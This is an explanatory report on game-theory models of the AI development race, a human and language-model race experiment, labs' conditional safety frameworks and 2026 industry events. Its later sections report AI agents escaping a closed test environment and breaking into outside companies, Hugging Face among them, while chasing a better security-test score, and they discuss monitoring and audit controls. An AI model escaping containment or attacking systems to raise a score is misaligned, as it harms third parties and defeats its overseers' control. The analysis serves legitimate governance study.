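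Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of launching it, p the chance that it is safe, and D what each player loses in a disaster. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected results are

launching first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

launching second: −(1 − p)D

Going first is better by pV − I. The loss D has dropped out, because a player suffers it whichever of them launched.

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two companies from the earlier example, compete for an AGI worth 100. Launching costs 10, and the AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe.

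| Alder's expected result | Disaster costs each 200 | Disaster costs each 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder launches first | −30 | −750 |
| Birch launches first | −80 | −800 |
| Nobody launches | 0 | 0 |

Alder does 50 better by beating Birch, however bad the disaster is. It would rather go first than second as soon as V exceeds I/p, which is about 17. But launching is worth more than nothing only if V exceeds

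(I + (1 − p)D)/p

which is 150 when the loss is 200. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", because a company there launches even though it expects to lose by it. If the loss is 2,000, the region stretches from 17 to 1,350. A worse disaster makes more launches irrational without preventing any of them.

Tan's comparison omits the last row of the table, which matters because Alder would prefer 0 to −30 if it could count on Birch to wait. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will not wait. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

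There is a good argument for Tan's assumption if launching will one day be worth it on its own. Suppose Alder expects Birch to launch next month. If one more month adds little safety, Alder does better to launch this month. Birch can foresee that, so it wants to launch earlier still. The launch date keeps getting earlier until going first is no better than going second. But the argument works only if a launch is final, so that the other company can't respond.

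Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive if its enemy doesn't strike either. The harm from a war therefore counts only against striking. In Tan's version of the deterrence game, a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive.

Fear of disaster can even speed up a launch. If Alder thinks its own AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe and Birch's has only a 50 percent chance, launching first also protects Alder from Birch's carelessness. This adds 20 to the advantage of launching first when the loss from a disaster is 200, and 200 when the loss is 2,000. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

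He concludes that a smaller AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. But his formula supports this only for a warning about how bad a disaster would be. A warning that instead lowered p from 60 to 10 percent would reduce Alder's advantage from 50 to 0, because a winner would then have little chance of enjoying the prize.

### Companies that can slow down and speed up again

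In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than AI does when the companies race. A disaster can end both companies' profits, but only once the leading company's AI goes beyond what people know how to make safe.

The result depends on the hazard rate, the yearly chance of the disaster given that it has not happened yet. Suppose racing raises a company's own profit by 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 25 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as AI does in a race. If both companies race, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. If both pace, meaning they slow to the speed of safety, their profits grow by 2.5 percent a year and there is no danger. Both companies therefore prefer pacing if the hazard rate in a race is above 2.5 percent a year.

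But a company whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down. Its own progress then adds 15 percent a year to its profit instead of 30. It keeps racing unless the danger it can avoid is above 15 percent a year.

| Hazard rate in a race | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 percent a year | Racing |
| 2.5 to 15 percent | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15 percent | Pacing |

In general, if a is the rate at which a company's progress raises its own profit, b the rate at which it lowers the rival's, and g the speed of safety as a fraction of racing speed, the two limits are

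(1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a

These simple formulas apply directly when the hazard rate doesn't depend on how far AI has gone past the safety limit. If the rate rises with that distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a constant rate that makes racing equally valuable.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because companies give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advanced at 80 percent of racing speed, the limits would fall to 1 and 6 percent. Higher profits from racing make pacing harder. If racing added 200 percent a year to a company's profit, and safety again advanced at half of racing speed, the upper limit would be a hazard rate of 100 percent a year, at which the companies could expect a disaster within about a year.

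In the middle range, the companies are in something like a stag hunt. Suppose the hazard rate is 10 percent, both companies discount later profits by 10 percent a year, and one of them has reached the safety limit with a lead equal to one year of racing. If it slows to the speed of safety, its rival catches up in two years, and the value of slowing depends on what the rival does then.

| What the leader does | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
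|---|---|
| Slows, and both then pace | 10.6 |
| Never slows, while the rival races | 6.7 |
| Slows, but both then race | 6.1 |

In the first row, the leader gives up its whole lead and still ends up much better off. It would do this only if it expected the rival to slow down after catching up.

An agreement to pace can come too late. A leader that has already passed the safety limit has to stop completely and wait for safety to catch up. During the pause, existing models remain dangerous and profits stop growing. With the same numbers, two evenly matched companies would pause for up to about eight years. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would keep racing, even though both were willing to pace in safer conditions.

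Each company can threaten to race forever if the other speeds up, and this threat works much as it does for Ada and Ben. Fudenberg and Koh show that, if the hazard rate never exceeds the upper limit, the threat can sustain pacing exactly when both companies prefer it to racing. If the companies think the danger is small, the threat can't make them prefer pacing.

### Progress that rivals can't see

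Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which companies can hide a new model until they deploy it, after a fixed delay. A company can then race in secret while its rival advances only as fast as safety does. If the delay is two years and safety advances at half of racing speed, the secret racer is a year's worth of racing ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up.

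The formula for the longest delay at which pacing still holds gives these results with the same profit and discount rates as before.

| Hazard rate in a race | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 6 months |
| 5 percent | 2.6 years |
| 10 percent | 8.9 years |

Secrecy does the most harm when the companies only slightly prefer pacing. Above the upper limit of 15 percent, pacing can last however long the delay is, because a company would not want to race even in secret. But it is also an equilibrium for both companies to race, whatever the delay, so seeing each other's laboratories would make pacing possible but would not guarantee it.

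The result is different if a company that stops can never restart, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume in *Racing to Ruin*. They also assume that danger comes from building stronger AI, not from using what exists, and that the hazard rate rises as AI advances. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop once the danger of going further outweighs what one company would gain by going further alone, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will then want to stop too.

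That point can come late. In a simple version with the same profit rates as before, both companies stop when the hazard rate reaches 30 percent a year, the rate at which racing raises a company's own profit. Together they would do best to stop at 5 percent, where the danger cancels the growth in both companies' profits. Seeing each other keeps the companies from racing forever, but each still ignores the profit it takes from the other.

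Racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium if news of a stop arrives slowly enough. With the same profit and discount rates and a constant hazard rate of 35 percent, this happens when the news takes more than ten years on average to arrive.

Faster news doesn't always help, however. Suppose each company fears that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. They might agree to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. The sooner proof arrives, the less dangerous it is to keep going until then. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each company thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the example's rates are yearly, an agreement to stop together can hold when proof takes more than about 2.3 years on average. It fails when proof takes between about seven months and 2.3 years. Below seven months,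 it can make sense for a company to stop first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

Even good monitoring may become less effective during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that freeze AI capability while their computing power keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. In the example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating when the pause began, but less than six months if it started two years later. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

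### Three companies and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan asks how much faster three competing companies go than they would under one rule. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate AI engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses once what fraction of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

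When the three companies race, they spend 50 percent on capability and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that would be best for them as a group, they finish in 69 months, and the chance falls to about 6 percent. Delay helps because safety research continues and makes every later model less dangerous.

Gan measures the danger by adding up the monthly hazard rates over the whole period. A total of 1.39 corresponds to the 75 percent chance. Suppose this total would fall by v if all three companies delayed by a month. Each company produces a third of the danger, so if only one delays, the total falls by only v/3, though that company still waits the whole month.

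Waiting has two costs. The company discounts later profits by 0.25 percent a month. It also becomes less likely to win the prize, and Gan's numbers put that cost at 2.5 percent of what the company has at stake. It therefore accepts another month only if v is at least

3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 percent

If all the companies wait equally, none loses ground, and the delay prevents all of v. Together, they should then accept another month of delay whenever v is at least 0.25 percent. In the main version of the model, v shrinks as companies slow down, so they keep slowing until v falls to the relevant threshold.

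With N companies, the figure for a competing company is

N × (r + k × w × (N − 1)/N)

where r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and w is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. Gan uses 0.25 percent for r, 7.5 percent for k and one-half for w. A company a year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one-third if all three are level.

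The companies race because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the risk it creates for the other two. Gan removes these two causes one at a time.

| | Least a month's delay must lower the hazard | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
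| Each company counts all the risk it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first, while companies still count only a third of the risk they add, lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, or 91 percent of the total reduction. If companies already count all the risk they add, removing the contest lowers it from 33 to 6 percent, only 39 percent of the total reduction. The shares differ because the two forces multiply each other. When a company counts only a third of its risk, every reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much against that risk. Averaged over both orders, removing the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction, but neither order is more correct than the other.

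The common rule is close to a pause. It works in the model because computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months the companies have almost 2,900 times as much as at the start, so even a tiny fraction of it allows a great deal of research. If governments would accept only a 12-month delay, the best common rule would leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

### One careful company, more rivals, open research and audits

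If one of the three companies adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the drop the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the rivals had not reacted, the chance would have been about 61 percent, so most of the improvement comes from the careful company's own models and little comes from its influence on rivals.

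Gan finds that rivals don't always slow down when one company slows slightly. Their response depends on the size of the prize compared with the rest of what a company has at stake. In a three-company race, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times as large as those other stakes, and speed up if it is less than that. In Gan's main case the prize is exactly three times as large, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint.

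In Gan's model, adding companies makes the race faster. Two companies would spend 11 percent on capability, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, with an 81 percent chance. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company instead adds its own danger, the companies may race less hard, but total risk still rises with the number of companies in all the cases Gan calculated, from one company to five.

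Gan shows that if every company published each discovery about capability immediately, companies would choose the same pace as under the common rule. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so all of them would get the benefits of speed along with the added danger.

In practice, companies publish less completely than the model assumes. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private can still hope to win. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals read the discoveries. Its result is a good argument that secrecy intensifies the race, but a weak one for releasing dangerous AI models.

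In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that asks for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit. Gan estimates that if such audits made every company use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to 4 percent. The difference is so large partly because, without a limit, safer companies can race harder, and they raise the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 75 percent.

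Those companies would have no computing power left for their customers. This is possible in the model because Gan leaves out the money that customers pay. A real company needs that income, so the model probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up in response to audits. In a less extreme calculation, if safety research became 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but faster racing would bring it back up to 66 percent. Audits could still help a good deal despite the faster racing.

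### Where the numbers stop working

All of Gan's figures describe an invented scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing companies spend 50 percent on capability, then calculates how strongly the contest must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if the other assumptions were true, but it can't show that the contest is strong in reality.

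If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4 percent, but the contest accounts for less of that reduction. Removing the contest achieves 69 percent of the reduction if it is done first and 20 percent if it is done second.

The calculation fails if the chance is below about 12 percent. The companies would then spend more than 50 percent on capability even if speed didn't help them win anything, so no strength of contest fits the assumption. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a race at full speed, so the right figure for the model should be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

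The calculation also fails if the race lasts less than about 13 months. The danger per month is then so high that going faster can be safer, because people spend less time exposed to a dangerous AI. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed, companies in such a short race spend the maximum on capability. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, which seems optimistic unless those systems can help control their successors.

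### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement about whether fear restrains companies comes from differences in how much a company can reduce the danger by holding back. Even a terrible loss can't influence a company's choice if that choice doesn't change the chance of suffering it. In Tan's race, a company can't make itself any safer by holding back, because its rival will launch anyway. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the leader can remove the danger completely, at least until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, each of the three companies controls a third of the danger.

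Whether companies can change course matters for the same reason. In Tan's model, a launch ends the race, so rivals have no later chance to reward restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies can slow down, watch what happens and speed up again. Real developers can reverse most of their decisions. They can postpone training a model or withdraw one that runs on their own computers, but they can't take back a model that people have downloaded or one that has escaped their control. Tan's model fits such an irreversible step best, and Fudenberg and Koh's fits the years before it.

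Being able to reverse a decision helps only if rivals find out about it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies see each other's progress, so they can slow down in response to a rival's restraint. Cooperation becomes harder the longer it takes them to learn of that progress. In Gan's model, three companies choose their research spending once and never react to what they see later. That rules out the threats and promises that make pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so Gan may overstate how badly companies would do without a common rule.

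The models also differ in how the danger grows. Tan makes the disaster worse, while Fudenberg and Koh make it more likely and fix a company's loss at its own future profits. With that loss fixed, a company may not change its choice if it learns that a disaster would kill a billion people instead of a million, but it could if it learns that the disaster is twice as likely.

Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted what the public would lose. In Tan's race, even that would not be enough, because the public suffers the same loss whoever launches. Only a charge on the company that launched the unsafe AI changes the comparison. Tan calculates that this charge must be twice what each player would lose in a disaster, which makes the launcher count both players' losses. For Alder that would be 400, which may be more than the company is worth.

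## How people and AI companies have behaved under rivalry

The models of AI races assume that each player works out which choice benefits it most and makes that choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online and matched them in pairs, each person playing a company in a race to develop a technology.

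### A race between pairs of strangers

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned the player more in that round.

| Player's payment for the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
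| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew when it would end. The player further ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied got 50 each.

After the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything he had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which he had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. Losers faced no setback and kept what they had earned in the rounds.

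Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and people who liked gambling would choose it more often. In fact, people chose Unsafe about equally often in the two groups, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced. People in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, took more risks, but the difference wasn't statistically clear from the second round on.

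The rules of the game may explain part of this. Suppose Ada and Ben play for nine rounds and Ben always chooses Safe. If Ada does too, they tie and she earns 59. If she chooses Unsafe just once, she finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. That choice gives her a 7 percent chance of a setback when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and a 10 percent chance when it is 90 percent. She earns 103 on average in the first case and 99 in the second, so the maximum risk makes little difference to her decision to get ahead.

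The maximum makes a large difference when both players choose Unsafe in every round. Each then earns 61 on average if it is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. In the 10 percent group, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones, so that group wasn't in a race to the bottom.

### What predicted unsafe choices

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions for other patterns. The clearest was that participants tended to copy their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. For example, if half of participants would choose Unsafe after their rival chose Safe, about 65 percent would do so after their rival chose Unsafe.

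The effect of falling behind was less clear. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. If being behind had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance almost 5 percent of the time, or 11 percent in a version of the analysis that ignored first-round choices. After a participant had taken a risk and the rival hadn't, being behind no longer made another risk more likely. This weaker result therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title.

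The finding about rivals' moves is more robust because it held in every version of the analysis. It still doesn't prove that one player's risk-taking caused the other's. If both players grow bolder as a race goes on, unsafe moves by one will tend to follow unsafe moves by the other even if neither is reacting. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their data don't establish causation. They also hadn't predicted these patterns, so someone needs to repeat the experiment with the predictions made in advance.

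The result doesn't show that people were afraid of losing. Someone half a step behind a rival who is playing safe can catch up and share the prize only by making an Unsafe move.

Two features of the design matter more for AI. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more risk people take when competing than when working alone. A setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risks, whereas a frontier developer's accident could hurt its rivals and everyone else, so the experiment didn't test whether a shared danger would restrain people. It is decent evidence that people match a competitor's risks when the prize goes to whoever is ahead. But the participants, 44 percent of whom were from South Africa, didn't have the boards, lawyers and years to think that companies have.

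### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game in August with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as the players. The team, which included Fernández Domingos and Han, tested seven models in races of two to five players.

The team first checked whether the models understood the game. Models that recited the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Giving them the correct arithmetic or relabeling the two choices could change how they played, although the game was the same.

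The models raced in different ways, and even two that chose Unsafe about equally often could react quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew, but that comparison is hard to interpret because the round payments also change with the size of the group. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 per round in a two-player game but loses 0.2 per round in a five-player game.

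Pham and colleagues present their results as exploratory and limited to the models and instructions they used. Researchers can't save money by using chatbots in place of human participants to study how people behave in a race.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks describing how they will test their models and what safeguards they will add as the models become more dangerous. At least three developers have made some of these plans depend on what their rivals do.

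OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers such as help with biological weapons. When OpenAI published the second version in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

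The conditions are stricter than a promise to match rivals. If two companies must each stay more protective than the other, they can't push each other into weaker safeguards. The weak point is the test of overall risk, because once a dangerous model is on the market, one more adds little, much as one more cow does little harm to a crowded pasture. Suppose the first careless release creates a 5% risk of catastrophe and each later one adds half a percentage point. Every later developer can truthfully call its own addition small, but ten of them would double the risk to 10%.

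Anthropic has changed its position more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company would have had to pause if it couldn't put those measures in place in time, a duty that did not depend on what anyone else did.

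Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because of a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others went on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument resembles Polborn's model, in which every developer ends up with the restrictions of the least cautious one.

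An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
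| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped double the speed of AI progress.

The first two promises resemble the behaviour that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader slows down, lets its rival catch up and stays careful if the rival is careful too. The table has no row for a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation people worry about most. In that case Anthropic may pause but is not required to. The promises also depend on strong evidence about rivals, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

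Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, likewise wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accused Anthropic of abandoning many of its commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He is right that the company withdrew a promise that others may have relied on. But competition may not have been the whole cause. Holden Karnofsky, who argued within Anthropic for rewriting the policy, said that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals work better, which could be true even for a company without rivals.

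These clauses are good evidence of what developers expect but weaker evidence of what they have done, since Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A company that had lowered its standards under pressure would also have a reason not to disclose it, so OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is useful.

### Shorter tests and investors' money

There is little direct evidence that rivalry has shortened safety tests. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had cut its safety reviews considerably since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier. The prisoner's dilemma predicts faster testing, but OpenAI had also automated part of the work. An automated test that takes a day may be as thorough as one that took people a month, or much less thorough, and the time alone doesn't show which.

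The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, fear of rivals could explain why the executives dismissed the warnings, but executives in a monopoly ignore warnings too.

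The sums at stake are very large. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus for selling Anthropic's shares to the public, in which the company laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Around the same time, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

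Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would put off its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". He may have expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder, though companies postpone listings for many reasons, and private investors who pay $30 billion also want a return.

Stein's argument that managers cut what investors can't see suggests that this pressure would affect the less visible parts of a company's safety work. Investors can easily see a delay that a chief executive announces in an essay, and can ask what it is for, but they can't easily see that a safety team is two people short or that nobody scheduled an extra week of testing. A company could therefore be sincere about its public sacrifices and still give way to its investors where no outsider would notice.

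### Calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, people inside AI companies began to describe the competitive trap they were in. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way for countries to coordinate a worldwide pause in AI development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been trying to score better on a security test.

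More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, then signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

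The petition is better evidence than an outsider's opinion because the signatories feel the pressure at work, but they are also the employees who worry most. Their signatures don't show whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because these employees would have reason to sign in either case.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful ones go wrong, but he now thought an extra year or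 two would be well spent.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. It would give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. The second step was common limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. The theory predicts this division. Admitting outside evaluators means some loss of secrecy and some trouble, but it barely slows a company down, so Anthropic could go first without much risk to its position. Slowing down could make it fall behind its competitors, so Amodei wanted them to slow down as well.

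### An accord without penalties

On 29 September, President Trump hosted the heads of several competing companies at the White House, where they signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

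The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
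4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties, but it leaves open whether some of its terms should one day become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

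Talk without penalties often worked in the experiments of Ostrom and colleagues, but those groups saw their total after every round and so knew when somebody had cheated. Under the accord, reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, lets rivals see what the auditors found. A company that suspects the others of complying only superficially has no way to find out, and in the race experiment people quickly matched the risks they thought a rival was taking.

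The accord also sets no limit on speed, which is what the companies compete over, so it deals with careless work more than with haste. In Gan's model, audits alone lower the risk, but much less than audits combined with a speed limit. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as complete.

OpenAI didn't slow its products. At its annual developer conference that same day, it presented a range of more independent AI products, including a personal assistant. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had described the company's coming model Astra as its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, at which a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards for release. The company may be racing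 its rivals, or it may believe its safeguards are good enough, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the launch alone.

### Companies that bore a cost alone

Two developers each slowed down unilaterally, which neither would have done if they were in a simple prisoner's dilemma and cared only about winning.

OpenAI paused training of its own models after the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman described as the first breach he had felt "viscerally". On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which sets out plans for more secure research systems and wider monitoring of models' reasoning as they work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing power required. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position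 and proposed that all developers face the same checks before going past agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a partly AI-written summary of the company's post.

OpenAI gave something up by pausing, but a purely selfish company might have paused too. Its agents had just attacked other businesses, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and driven customers away. Pausing to fix security after agents escape is therefore only weak evidence that a company cares about anyone else.

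Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of data. The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research on making models more capable.

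Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the lead. The delay probably shrinks the lead by less than that, since a company can continue other research while pretraining waits. Better protection for the weights also benefits Anthropic directly, because a stolen model would help its competitors. Even so, the company gave up time it could have used, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when one might have expected strong pressure from new investors.

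How rivals react will be more informative than the delay itself, because the models differ on whether rivals should slow down too or use the time to get ahead. A few days after the announcement, it was too early to tell how they would react.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that restraint can benefit an AI company. He writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits had done so, he says, those companies almost always became much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top".

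The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can judge safety work better than customers can. Standards have risen elsewhere when, as here, the people a company wanted to attract could tell which companies were careful. However, the only evidence offered for the mechanism is Amodei's word, and it supports his own strategy. He also admits that a company raises others' standards more when it is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

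### Other reasons to hurry

Much of this conduct fits the models of a race, but it would also fit several other explanations, each of which requires a different remedy.

A company may cut its tests because its leaders think the danger is small. When Alder, one of the two invented companies, shortened its tests, it gained 10 from a better chance of winning and lost 4 from an added 2-point risk of catastrophe. Suppose Alder's leaders believe the added risk is 2 points, but it is really 6. They expect to gain 6 by cutting the tests, but they lose 2, because the loss from the added risk is 12 rather than 4. From outside, Alder looks like a company in a prisoner's dilemma, but it needs better evidence about the risk more than it needs an agreement with Birch.

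Amodei expresses some of this optimism in his essays. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", that stopping AI development would be undesirable as well as infeasible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Someone who holds those views would build AI even without a rival, though perhaps more slowly.

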